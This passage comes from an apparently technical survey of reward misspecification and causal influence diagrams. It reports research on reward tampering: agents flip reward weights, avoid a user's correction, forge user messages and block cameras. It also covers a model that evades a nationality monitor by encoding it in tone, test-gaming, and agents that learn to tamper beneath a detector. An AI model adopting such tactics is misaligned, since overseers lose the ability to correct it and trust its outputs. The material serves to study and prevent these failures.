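The other way is to ask the expert. The experimenter collects states by running a mixture of the candidate policies and finds the states where the candidates disagree most. The expert says what to do in those states, and the experimenter scores each G by how well its policy predicts the replies. A frame with the brake light on and an empty road is very informative, because candidates that use the light will brake and the others won't. A frame with both the light and a pedestrian is almost useless.

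On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified exactly the true causes. After tens of episodes, the clones did about as well as clones that had never seen the previous action, while GAIL needed 1,500 episodes on Hopper. On the Atari games, the search matched the unconfounded clones on Pong and UpNDown and did better than the confounded clone on Enduro, while GAIL never did better than chance.

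Starting the search from the sets that best fit the recordings gave only a small advantage, so nearly all of the improvement came from the interventions.

Asking the expert closed part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper with few queries, but running the policies gave better final rewards. On Atari, the queries were ineffective. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. That seems plausible for a game like Pong, where a policy could agree with the expert in most frames and still miss the ball.

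Both searches need each input to represent one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together with a random rotation, the reward after 30 episodes fell from −137 to −145, and the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. The pixels of a camera image mix things together much more than that, so for the Atari games they first used a β-VAE, a network that compressed each image into 30 or 50 features that vary as independently as possible. This worked well enough on Pong. When they scrambled the features the search had rejected, the ball and paddles stayed in place and only the digit showing the previous action changed. But the compression itself reduced performance somewhat.

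Running the policies also requires a measure of success. The simulators supplied the true reward, which a developer working from human judgements doesn't have.

### Correcting the clone's own runs

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the most widely used method of querying an expert. The developer trains a clone, lets it act, and asks the expert for the right action in each state the clone reached. The developer then adds those states and actions to the training data, retrains the clone, and repeats the process.

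DAgger can supply the combinations that the recordings lack, even though it doesn't search for causes. If a clone brakes by mistake, the light comes on while the road is clear, and the expert's correction is to release the brake. After enough such corrections, a policy that relies on the light no longer fits the data. The corrections also show the clone how to recover from its errors, which it wouldn't learn from a list of true causes.

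DAgger's drawback is that it needs many expert labels. De Haan and colleagues found that it took hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match the rewards their own method reached with far fewer queries. Their method needed the expert only to help choose between sets of inputs, while DAgger also collects labels in states where every plausible policy would act the same way.

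### Randomising only the start

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) intervene only at the start of each demonstration. The experimenter randomizes the starting state, such as the angle of a pole balanced on a cart, and the expert then takes over. Their method uses neither expert queries nor rewards.

Across many demonstrations, their algorithm then runs two statistical tests for each feature of the image. One checks whether some variable in the starting state is related to the feature in the first frame. The other checks whether the same variable is related to anything the expert does in the next few steps. If no variable passes both tests, the algorithm hides the feature from the clone.

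The algorithm has to use the starting state because later variables are affected by the same earlier events, so nearly all of them correlate. The starting state is drawn at random, with no earlier events to create these correlations. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, a square in the corner of the image changes colour with the expert's previous action, much like the brake light. The expert has not yet acted in the first frame, so the colour is unrelated to the starting state and the algorithm hides the square.

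Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm almost never hides a feature that the expert uses. It can still keep a useless one, such as a speedometer that the driver never looks at. The speedometer would pass both tests because speed affects both the reading and the driver's actions. Randomising the start never makes the algorithm keep more useless features, and in some systems makes it keep fewer.

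In both of their simulated tasks, clones with the features hidden did far better than ordinary clones. On CartPole they did almost as well as clones for which a person had covered the square. On a version of the Reacher arm task a gap remained, which Pfrommer and colleagues attribute to features the network had not fully separated.

### Relabelling what the agent now does

The counterpart of DAgger for a learned reward is to collect comparisons of the optimised policy's behaviour and refit the reward to them. Annotators who see an arm fold up and spin can rank it below one that reaches the target, and the refitted reward should no longer favour spinning.

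Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original runs, added the comparisons to the data, and trained the reward and the policy a little further. All the labels came from the true reward, and the learned reward's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

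Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, had more success with small language models. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice and the gold model labelled the pairs of answers. Wolf and colleagues then fitted a much smaller reward model and optimised a policy against it. In the first round, the policy's gold-model score became negative once its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at large divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

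More data explains only part of this. A reward model fitted to the latest round alone held up much better than the first reward model, even though it had no more comparisons, so it also matters which policy wrote the answers. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best.

Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and its average gold score in the last two rounds never rose above zero. Tien and colleagues also kept training the same policy, which may be why 50 rounds didn't help, although the tasks differ in many other ways. Restarting the robot's policy in each round would be a simple test of this explanation.

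Relabelling also gives the policy some influence over its future reward, because its answers become training data for the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) argues that optimising only for the current reward ignores this influence and creates a harmful feedback loop, even when the reward model is updated regularly. The paper proposes correcting the policy's training to account for the policy's effect on the next reward model.

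*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) responds to faults while the policy is still training. At intervals, a language model reads the policy's latest answers and writes penalties for undesirable behaviour that the reward model appears to reward. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score, but performance on external benchmarks eventually declined. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the benchmark results improved.

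The gains held even after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had discovered. This suggests relabelling known faults still leaves others for the agent to exploit. However, the penalties do more than correct errors in what the reward model learned from the labels, because they also add a language model's criteria for bad behaviour.

### Choosing comparisons that separate the features

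With relabelling, a developer usually learns of a fault only after a policy has exploited it, but some comparisons could reveal it sooner. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes an agent that crosses a grid carrying a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

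The IMPEC method picks the recorded run whose place in a ranking would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. A person then compares it with runs already in the ranking until its place is clear, which implies a comparison with every other run in the ranking. This saves the person time, because a hundred runs form 4,950 pairs but sorting them by repeated halving takes fewer than 600 answers. However, one mistaken answer can put a run in the wrong place and make many of the implied comparisons wrong.

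Chen and colleagues tested IMPEC on six small tasks, with five training runs each. IMPEC earned 17.65 on average on a task that involved getting past a row of lava, while standard preference learning earned 8.70, mostly because it sometimes learned the wrong goal. Every method did badly on a task that involved walking to a particular door. Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence for an improvement "not particularly strong".

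IMPEC also selects only from existing runs. If the agent stopped only at the goal in those runs, no choice of comparisons could distinguish still water from success. In one of the tasks, randomly appearing obstacles sometimes stop the agent elsewhere, which happens to provide the missing runs.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend producing the missing comparisons on purpose, by generating two answers to the same prompt that differ in a single feature. A small calculation shows the benefit. Suppose annotators choose a correct answer over an incorrect one of the same length 80 percent of the time, and a longer answer over an equally correct shorter one 55 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in score is the logarithm of the odds, so correctness is worth

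$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.39 \text{ points, and the extra length } \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20.$$

If the correct answer in every recorded pair were also the longer one, annotators would choose it 83 percent of the time. The reward model could then learn that correctness and length together add 1.59 to the reward, but not how much each contributes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that collecting comparisons that separate the two effects requires precise control over what a language model writes.

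In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to get that control by having a language model edit existing answers. In their method, Crome, the language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities, and the researchers add both versions to the training data as a pair, with the better one labeled as preferred.

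Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is any use there, so whatever still distinguishes them, such as length or tone, should earn nothing. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when Δ is zero.

The table shows the accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, measured on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

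| Accuracy (%) | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Crome | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

Crome's largest gain was in safety, but it did worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. With a model that reads both answers together and predicts the winner, Crome averaged 87.84 percent, compared with 82.54 percent for RRM. This version was also more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing.

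Srivastava and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of several answers. With 32 answers, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better in 45 percent of cases, the standard model's better in 22 percent, and the two equal in the rest. Crome's lead grew with the number of answers, which is encouraging, but choosing among 32 answers is mild optimisation compared with a long run of reinforcement learning.

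### Does an edit change only one thing?

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the edits are approximate and may change other features besides the intended one. Making an answer clearer may make it longer, and a paraphrase may alter the facts. If every improved answer is also longer, the edited pairs have the same problem as the recorded ones, and the reward model again learns only the total of 1.59.

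The ties are meant to correct this. They include the edited pairs, now attached to an unrelated question, where the longer answer is not labeled as better. But a reward model could fit both kinds of pair by ignoring length in irrelevant answers and rewarding it in relevant ones. Crome's supporting theorem doesn't rule this out. It shows that the number of irrelevant features hardly affects the error if the edits are perfect and relevant features don't affect irrelevant ones. The second condition fails for length if clearer answers take more words.

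A developer could test the editor by having it rewrite answers without changing their substance and measuring how far the scores move. The developer could also show edited pairs to people who don't know the intended change and ask them to list every difference they notice.

The labels of edited pairs also need checking, because they follow from the instruction to improve or degrade the answer and so reflect the language model's list of what matters more than any experiment on annotators. If that list included a confident tone, training with Crome would make the reward model favour it. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker language model, Crome's average fell from 87.84 to 85.15 percent, which was still better than RRM's.

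### A trial that records only test scores

Suppose a school runs a randomised trial of the tutoring agent's two methods. It gives 50 pupils ten hours of teaching and another 50 ten hours of drilling, then records their test scores. On the earlier figures, the taught pupils gain 10 points and the drilled pupils gain 30. The trial is sound because no confounder separates the groups, and drilling does raise scores by 20 points more than teaching. A larger trial would only make the school more certain of this, and an agent that learned from the results would choose drilling.

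With S for the score and K for knowledge, the trial estimates the left-hand quantity, and the school needs the one on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{drill})] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{teach})] = 20, \qquad \mathbb{E}[K \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{drill})] - \mathbb{E}[K \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{teach})] = -10.$$

The trial does expose the fault if the school also gives each pupil the oral examination that nobody can drill for. Its marks are noisy and vary between pupils with a standard deviation of about 14, but with 50 pupils in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of only about 2.8. The taught pupils' lead of 10 points is therefore easy to see.

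Interventions can therefore correct a misread label, but not a label that is merely an effect of the goal. The experiments above tested only misreading, because their labels could not differ from the goal. De Haan's and Tien's simulators supplied the true reward, and Wolf's gold model defined what counted as a good answer.

New data from human annotators can repeat the annotators' biases. If annotators favour confident medical answers, each new round of comparisons will record that preference, and the refitted reward model will reproduce it more accurately. OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o had the same weakness.

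Intervening on the labelling process can sometimes prevent a policy from earning reward without achieving the goal. For example, a developer could rewrite every answer in the same flat tone before annotators see it, so that the policy can't earn more reward by sounding confident. This only works for shortcuts the developer already knows about, and the policy may learn others.

### Trials that involve people

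Crashing a simulated car is harmless, but De Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a learner gets into. Scoring the policies by their rewards removes the need for an expert, but then each candidate policy has to drive, and most early candidates use the wrong inputs. Even tens of episodes, a very small number in a simulator, would be a very large number on a public road. The guarantee by Pfrommer and colleagues also requires every possible starting state to have some chance of occurring, which for a car would include moving at speed towards a pedestrian. Such methods belong in a simulator or on a closed track, although a simulator that omits the dashboard light can't reveal that a clone relies on it.

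An annotator who compares two written answers faces much less risk than someone who acts on a new policy's advice, particularly in an area like clinical counselling. Experiments on texts mainly require time and money, so they are the easiest kind to justify.

Refusing to experiment can also do harm. In the earlier clinic example, treatment A would cure 40 percent of all patients and treatment B 20 percent, but the records made B look better. If the clinic assigned 100 patients to A or B by coin toss, about 30 would recover, ten fewer than if everyone had received A. An agent that trusted the records would give everyone B and lose 20 recoveries in every 100 patients for as long as it was in use. The trial is easier to defend because nobody knows at the start which treatment is better, and the clinic can stop it once the answer is clear.

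Reducing the dose doesn't always reduce the total harm. The school's trial takes ten hours of teaching from each of 50 pupils, or 500 hours in total. If the school drilled each pupil for only one hour, the difference in knowledge would shrink from 10 points to 1, and detecting it equally clearly would take 100 times as many pupils, who would lose 5,000 hours in total.

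## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram

The school's trial compared drilling with teaching after somebody had thought of drilling. A causal diagram can reveal such a shortcut earlier, while the developer is still deciding what to reward, even if nobody knows how large each effect is.

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to identify an agent's incentives. These are causal graphs with added nodes for the agent's decisions and for what it maximises. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines them formally and proves which incentives the arrows allow.

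### Decisions, utilities and the paths between them

A square decision node stands for a choice the agent makes. A diamond-shaped utility node stands for something the agent maximises, and if there are several, the agent maximises their expected sum. Round chance nodes stand for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node marks a direct cause, as in an ordinary causal graph. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, marks a variable the agent observes before choosing. The decision has no equation until the agent picks a policy, which can depend only on the variables the agent observes through these links.

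An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means to higher utility. To make this exact, let $X_d$ be the value that X would take if the decision were d. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision went on affecting everything else as before. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy π*, some decision d gives

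$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o],$$

where o is what the agent observes.

The tutor's diagram has a decision A (how to spend the ten hours), chance nodes for knowledge K and drilling D, and the score S as the utility. The path A → K → S passes through the goal, knowledge, while A → D → S bypasses it. The best policy is to drill for ten hours, which leaves K at 0, D at 30 and the score at 30. To test for incentives, we change one variable at a time to the value it would have had after ten hours of teaching, and hold the other fixed. Changing K to 10 raises the score to 40, and changing D to 0 lowers it to 0. Both scores differ from 30, so the tutor has an incentive to control both variables.

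*Agent Incentives* proves that the diagram alone, without these numbers, is enough to show that the incentives are possible. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node through X. "Admits" means that at least one set of equations consistent with the arrows produces the incentive. If the head teacher locks the old test papers in the safe, the arrow from A to D disappears. Drilling still affects the score, but the tutor can no longer affect drilling, so it has no instrumental control incentive on drilling.

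A designer can also cut a path at the end where it reaches the utility. *Agent Incentives* describes a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, and a user with stronger emotions may be easier to predict. The designers can't shield the user's opinions from the posts, but they can reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changes in opinion no longer affect the utility. If that model is trained on data from users whom earlier posts have already influenced, its predictions will reflect that influence.

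This repair works because the designers want the user's opinions left alone. It would not work for the tutor, because a score predicted from what the pupil knew at the start gives the tutor no incentive to teach her.

### What a missing path proves

If a causal diagram has no directed path from the agent's decision through X to a utility node, the agent has no incentive to influence X, whatever equations relate the variables. This also holds for a more capable agent, provided the diagram is right.

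A path that is present proves much less. An arrow means that one variable may depend on another, but the equation may leave that variable out. The tutor's diagram looks the same whether an hour of drilling adds three points, half a point or nothing, although the tutor drills only in the first case. The diagram also doesn't show which incentive is stronger. The tutor has an incentive to influence the pupil's knowledge but doesn't act on it, because drilling increases the reward more. An agent may also fail to find a path that would increase its reward.

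An agent may still affect a variable when the path that would give it an incentive to do so is missing. Suppose the tutor's best policy is ten hours of drilling, which bores the pupil. If boredom has no effect on her score, the tutor has no incentive to bore her, but it does so anyway. The definition of an incentive deliberately excludes such side effects.

Suppose an agent makes several decisions, and every path from a variable to the utility runs through the agent's own later actions. Then the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. For example, a tutor might set a quiz and use the marks to choose its next lesson. If the marks affect the final score only through that choice, the tutor gains nothing by inflating them.

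### Two ways to tamper with a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies these rules to two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can gain reward by influencing the reward function, usually a program that turns information about the world into a number, or by influencing the function's inputs.

Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The reward at step t is

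$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The designers want diamonds, so the intended weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with them reversed by mistake. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, the user corrects both weights. Two other squares hold the weights, and stepping on one flips that weight between −1 and +1.

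With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the reward per step is 0 under both the original and the corrected weights, but 2 if both weights are +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plans well therefore sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. It raises its reward through the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, where $\Theta_2$ is the weights after its first action. The designers were counting on the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, where $S_2$ is the state of the grid. Walking around the user to avoid a correction also counts as tampering, because the designers assumed that the correction would happen.

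In another version, the agent and the reward function observe only the four squares to the agent's upper right. Certain squares add a false diamond to this view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with false diamonds and then going to the goal area. The path is $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, where O is the observation and $\Theta^O$ is the relationship between the objects on the grid and what the camera shows. If the agent relies on the same camera as the reward function, faking the view also makes the agent lose sight of the grid. It avoids this drawback if the reward function has its own camera.

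A causal diagram alone cannot show whether a change counts as input tampering. Everitt and colleagues count a change in the relationship between the world and the agent's observations as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designers intended, since an agent that turns its head also changes what the camera shows. For example, a teacher who whispers the answers has clearly tampered with the link between a pupil's knowledge and her paper. An hour of drilling creates the same kind of path around the goal in the diagram, but whether it counts as tampering depends on how much drilling the test's designers had in mind.

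### Scoring the future by today's reward function

The remedies for tampering with the reward function differ in which weights the agent uses to score an imagined future. In the table, the agent plans at step k and scores what happens at a later step t.

| Agent | Weights used for step t | Best behaviour on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Those in force at step t | Sets both weights to +1, collects rocks and diamonds |
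| Current reward, planning for later changes | Those in force at step k | Avoids the user and the weight squares, collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring later changes | Those in force at step k | Doesn't avoid the user, leaves the weight squares alone, collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The intended weights, inferred from the user's data | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
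| Counterfactual reward | Those a fixed safe policy would have led to | Collects diamonds |

Optimising the current reward function removes the arrow from later weights to the reward. The weights at step k were set before the agent chose its action, so the agent can't influence them. But at the next step it will plan with whatever weights are in force then, and it may undo its earlier work, for example by pushing rocks out of the goal area after pushing them in.

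An agent that takes this into account can gain by preventing the change, through the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. If it keeps the weights as they are, its later actions will serve its present aim. On the grid, this protects the mistake that the user was supposed to correct. The same behaviour would be useful if the weights were right and the danger came from accidents.

Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the only incentive such an agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. The assumptions are that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, that it carries no information about how the world will change, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on later reward functions. These assumptions can fail. For instance, if other agents can read the reward function, an agent might rewrite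 it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The alternative is an agent that plans as if it will make every later choice using its current weights and ignore any new ones. This removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, so the agent has no incentive to influence its reward function in either direction. This result no longer needs the assumption about information. The drawback is that the agent won't protect the function against accidents or intruders, and won't prepare for a correction it could have foreseen. For example, it heads for the rocks and changes course only after meeting the user on the way.

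The choice of learning algorithm, even when made for other reasons, may affect which kind of agent a developer gets. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes, while some versions of SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy it is following, may naturally plan for them.

### Treating feedback as evidence

Direct learning is based on the fact that a user's correction is also evidence of what the user wants. The agent maximises the intended reward $\Theta_*$, which it cannot observe. Because $\Theta_*$ influences the user's data D, the diagram has an arrow from $\Theta_*$ to D. It also has an arrow from $\Theta_*$ to the reward, but none from D to the reward. In the espresso machine example, the agent is rewarded for the pressure and reads the gauge only to estimate that pressure, so it would gain nothing by forcing the gauge.

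In RLHF, by contrast, the agent maximises the inferred score itself, so if it influences a label, its reward can rise once the developer refits the reward model.

In direct learning, the data affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only incentive is to make the data more informative about $\Theta_*$. This is mostly desirable, although an agent could also learn faster by forcing the user to answer questions. The result requires assumptions like the earlier ones: the data must affect the world only through the agent, contain no other information about how the world will change, and not be a direct input to the reward.

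What the agent learns from feedback then depends on the likelihood, $P(D \mid \Theta_*, S, A)$, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback for each thing the user might want. Nobody observes $\Theta_*$, so the likelihood can't be fitted to data and the designer has to specify it. One proposal assumes that users are approximately rational in pursuing their aims. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with.

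Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that the user wants diamonds and 10 percent sure that the user wants rocks. Each object of the kind the user wants gives a reward of 1, and each object of the other kind gives −1. The agent has time to deliver one diamond or two rocks. The expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the diamond and 2 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −1.6 for the two rocks.

The agent can also forge a message from the user asking for rocks. A correct likelihood gives the forged message the same probability whatever the user wants, so the agent's beliefs don't change and forging is pointless. Suppose instead that the agent computes the likelihood as if the user wrote every message and stated their wishes correctly 99 times in 100. The forged message then multiplies the odds on rocks by 99, from 1/9 to 11. The agent would be about 92 percent sure that the user wants rocks, and would expect a reward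 of about 1.67 from delivering two of them. If the agent can foresee this change, forging looks better to it than delivering the diamond.

The incentive returns here because the agent predicts the message correctly but misreads what it means. This is quite plausible because an agent can learn from experience which messages its actions produce, but it never observes what the user really wanted. If the agent made its predictions with the same faulty likelihood, it wouldn't plan to forge anything, but it would still believe a message it had produced by accident, just as the imitator deluded itself by taking its own choice of box as evidence of the prize.

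Human labels raise the same problem. Under the Bradley–Terry likelihood, labels depend only on the quality of the answers. If a confident tone also sways annotators, an agent using this likelihood will treat the approval it wins by sounding confident as evidence of a better answer.

### What a safe policy would have led to

The counterfactual design avoids specifying that likelihood. The agent imagines that it had followed a fixed, harmless policy from the start, such as going to the user's square and staying there. It predicts what the reward function would then have become and maximises that function in the real world. Its actual actions don't affect the imagined history, so there is no path from them to the weights it uses. As in direct learning, the only incentive left is to gather information, in this case about what the reward function would have been under the fixed policy.

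An agent can learn to make this prediction if users revise reward functions in a stable way that would be the same in both histories. Somebody still has to choose the safe policy, and the method can require a lot of computation. The agent may also disregard a correction that the user would not have made in the imagined history. Suppose it finds a new way of moving rocks that scratches the floor, and the user changes the reward function to forbid this. Under the safe policy, nobody would have scratched the floor or changed the function, so the agent has no reason to comply.

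A mixed design deals with part of this. The agent learns the intended reward by one of these two methods, but ignores any later changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process, and the agent has no incentive to interfere.

### Rewards based on history or belief

None of this stops an agent from taping pictures to its lens. One answer is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations instead of the latest observation. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task, a reward function exists that gives reward only while the agent follows that sequence. On the grid, it rewards the agent for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping.

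A designer who could write this function could usually program the behaviour directly, so Everitt and colleagues say the solution may be impractical. The path from the action through the camera to the reward also remains, although the agent no longer gains by using it, so the diagram alone can't show that the solution works. The solution doesn't stop the agent from replacing the reward function either, because the old function has no effect once it is replaced.

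A more practical answer is to reward the agent based on what it believes about the world. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures of diamonds can remember doing so, and if it has a good predictive model, it will still believe that the real diamond is outside the goal area. The path through the camera still remains because observations shape beliefs, so the protection depends on how accurate the agent's model is.

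The agent might then tamper with that model. Suppose the numbers (0.9, 0.1) mean "probably in the goal area" under today's model and "probably not" under tomorrow's. A reward function that still used the old meaning would then reward the agent for probably being outside the goal area. An agent that plans for such changes may have an incentive to preserve its model. An agent that ignores them has no incentive to influence its model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

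The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain reward from beliefs that the function misinterprets. Some observations must reveal progress on the task too, because training a model to predict observations gives it no other incentive to track that progress. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the closely related problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

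### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Experiments have tested two related designs in which a supervisor approves or disapproves of individual actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider an agent whose actions can corrupt the feedback it learns from. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

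Suppose an agent can work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. It currently does each half the time. An ordinary learner records 1 for working and 10 for pressing. With decoupled approval, the agent presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about. The average feedback is therefore 1 + 5 = 6 for working and 0 + 5 = 5 for pressing, which preserves the correct difference of 1 in favor of working.

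For methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, the general argument takes one line. Let k be the action in the question, δ(k) the true approval and c the corruption. Then the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big],$$

and the last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to one. Splitting the corruption off in this way is possible only because the agent draws the two actions independently, and because the corruption is the same whatever the question.

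Uesato and colleagues concede that this second condition is too strong for many real settings. Suppose the button instead makes the supervisor add 10 only when asked about pressing it. If the agent presses with probability p, pressing earns 10p on average and working earns 1, so decoupling protects the agent only while p is below 0.1. They suspect a limited guarantee like this could hold more generally if such actions are rare enough at first.

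The method was tested in a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The room also contains pairs of blocks, and the distance between the blocks in a pair stores the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing them.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
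| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came before decoupling was added, from having the agents learn from approval of each action without looking ahead. Those agents still threw the blocks around when they happened to pass them, but didn't seek them out. The approval was unusually good because it came from a network trained on the true rewards.

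When tested on an agent it had not seen before, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against the detector, the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains an agent to choose each action only for its immediate reward. That reward includes an overseer's approval for actions that seem likely to be useful later, so any long-term plan has to make sense to the overseer in advance.

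In the causal influence diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects later states, which affect later rewards, and all of those rewards count as utility. With MONA, later rewards no longer count for the present action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has an incentive on the present approval, so it might gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

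The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the task. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

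In another setting, the model rewrote each loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality.

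To find out how, they changed the nationality on the original applications and left everything else the same. The ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly moved. The ordinary model had been conveying nationality through its tone. In one case it described a teacher's finances favourably when the teacher was Welsh, and the same finances with concern when the teacher was English.

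The third setting is a grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, that agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of cases, while agents trained with MONA never did and completed the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

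MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision, and used the result as the approval for the rewritten text. The model again encoded nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone. In the diagram, this restores a path from the text through a later decision to the reward. Approval based on the overseer's own forecast avoids that path, but it limits the agent to strategies whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which experts took for a blunder and MONA would probably not have learned.

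The overseer may also be another learned model. Heath replaced the ideal approval on the camera grid with classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most results came from single runs. An agent that rarely gets anything done has few opportunities to cheat, so the result is little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

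Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. The programming model could still write a program that recognises the tests and returns memorised answers, and a chatbot could still flatter the user in one reply.

### Paths missing from the drawing

A causal diagram cannot reveal an incentive that depends on a path its author left out. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the causal relationships must be known, but argues that many of them follow from the developer's own design choices. This is true of the arrow from a reward program to a reward, but less true of the ways an agent can affect a person who supplies feedback.

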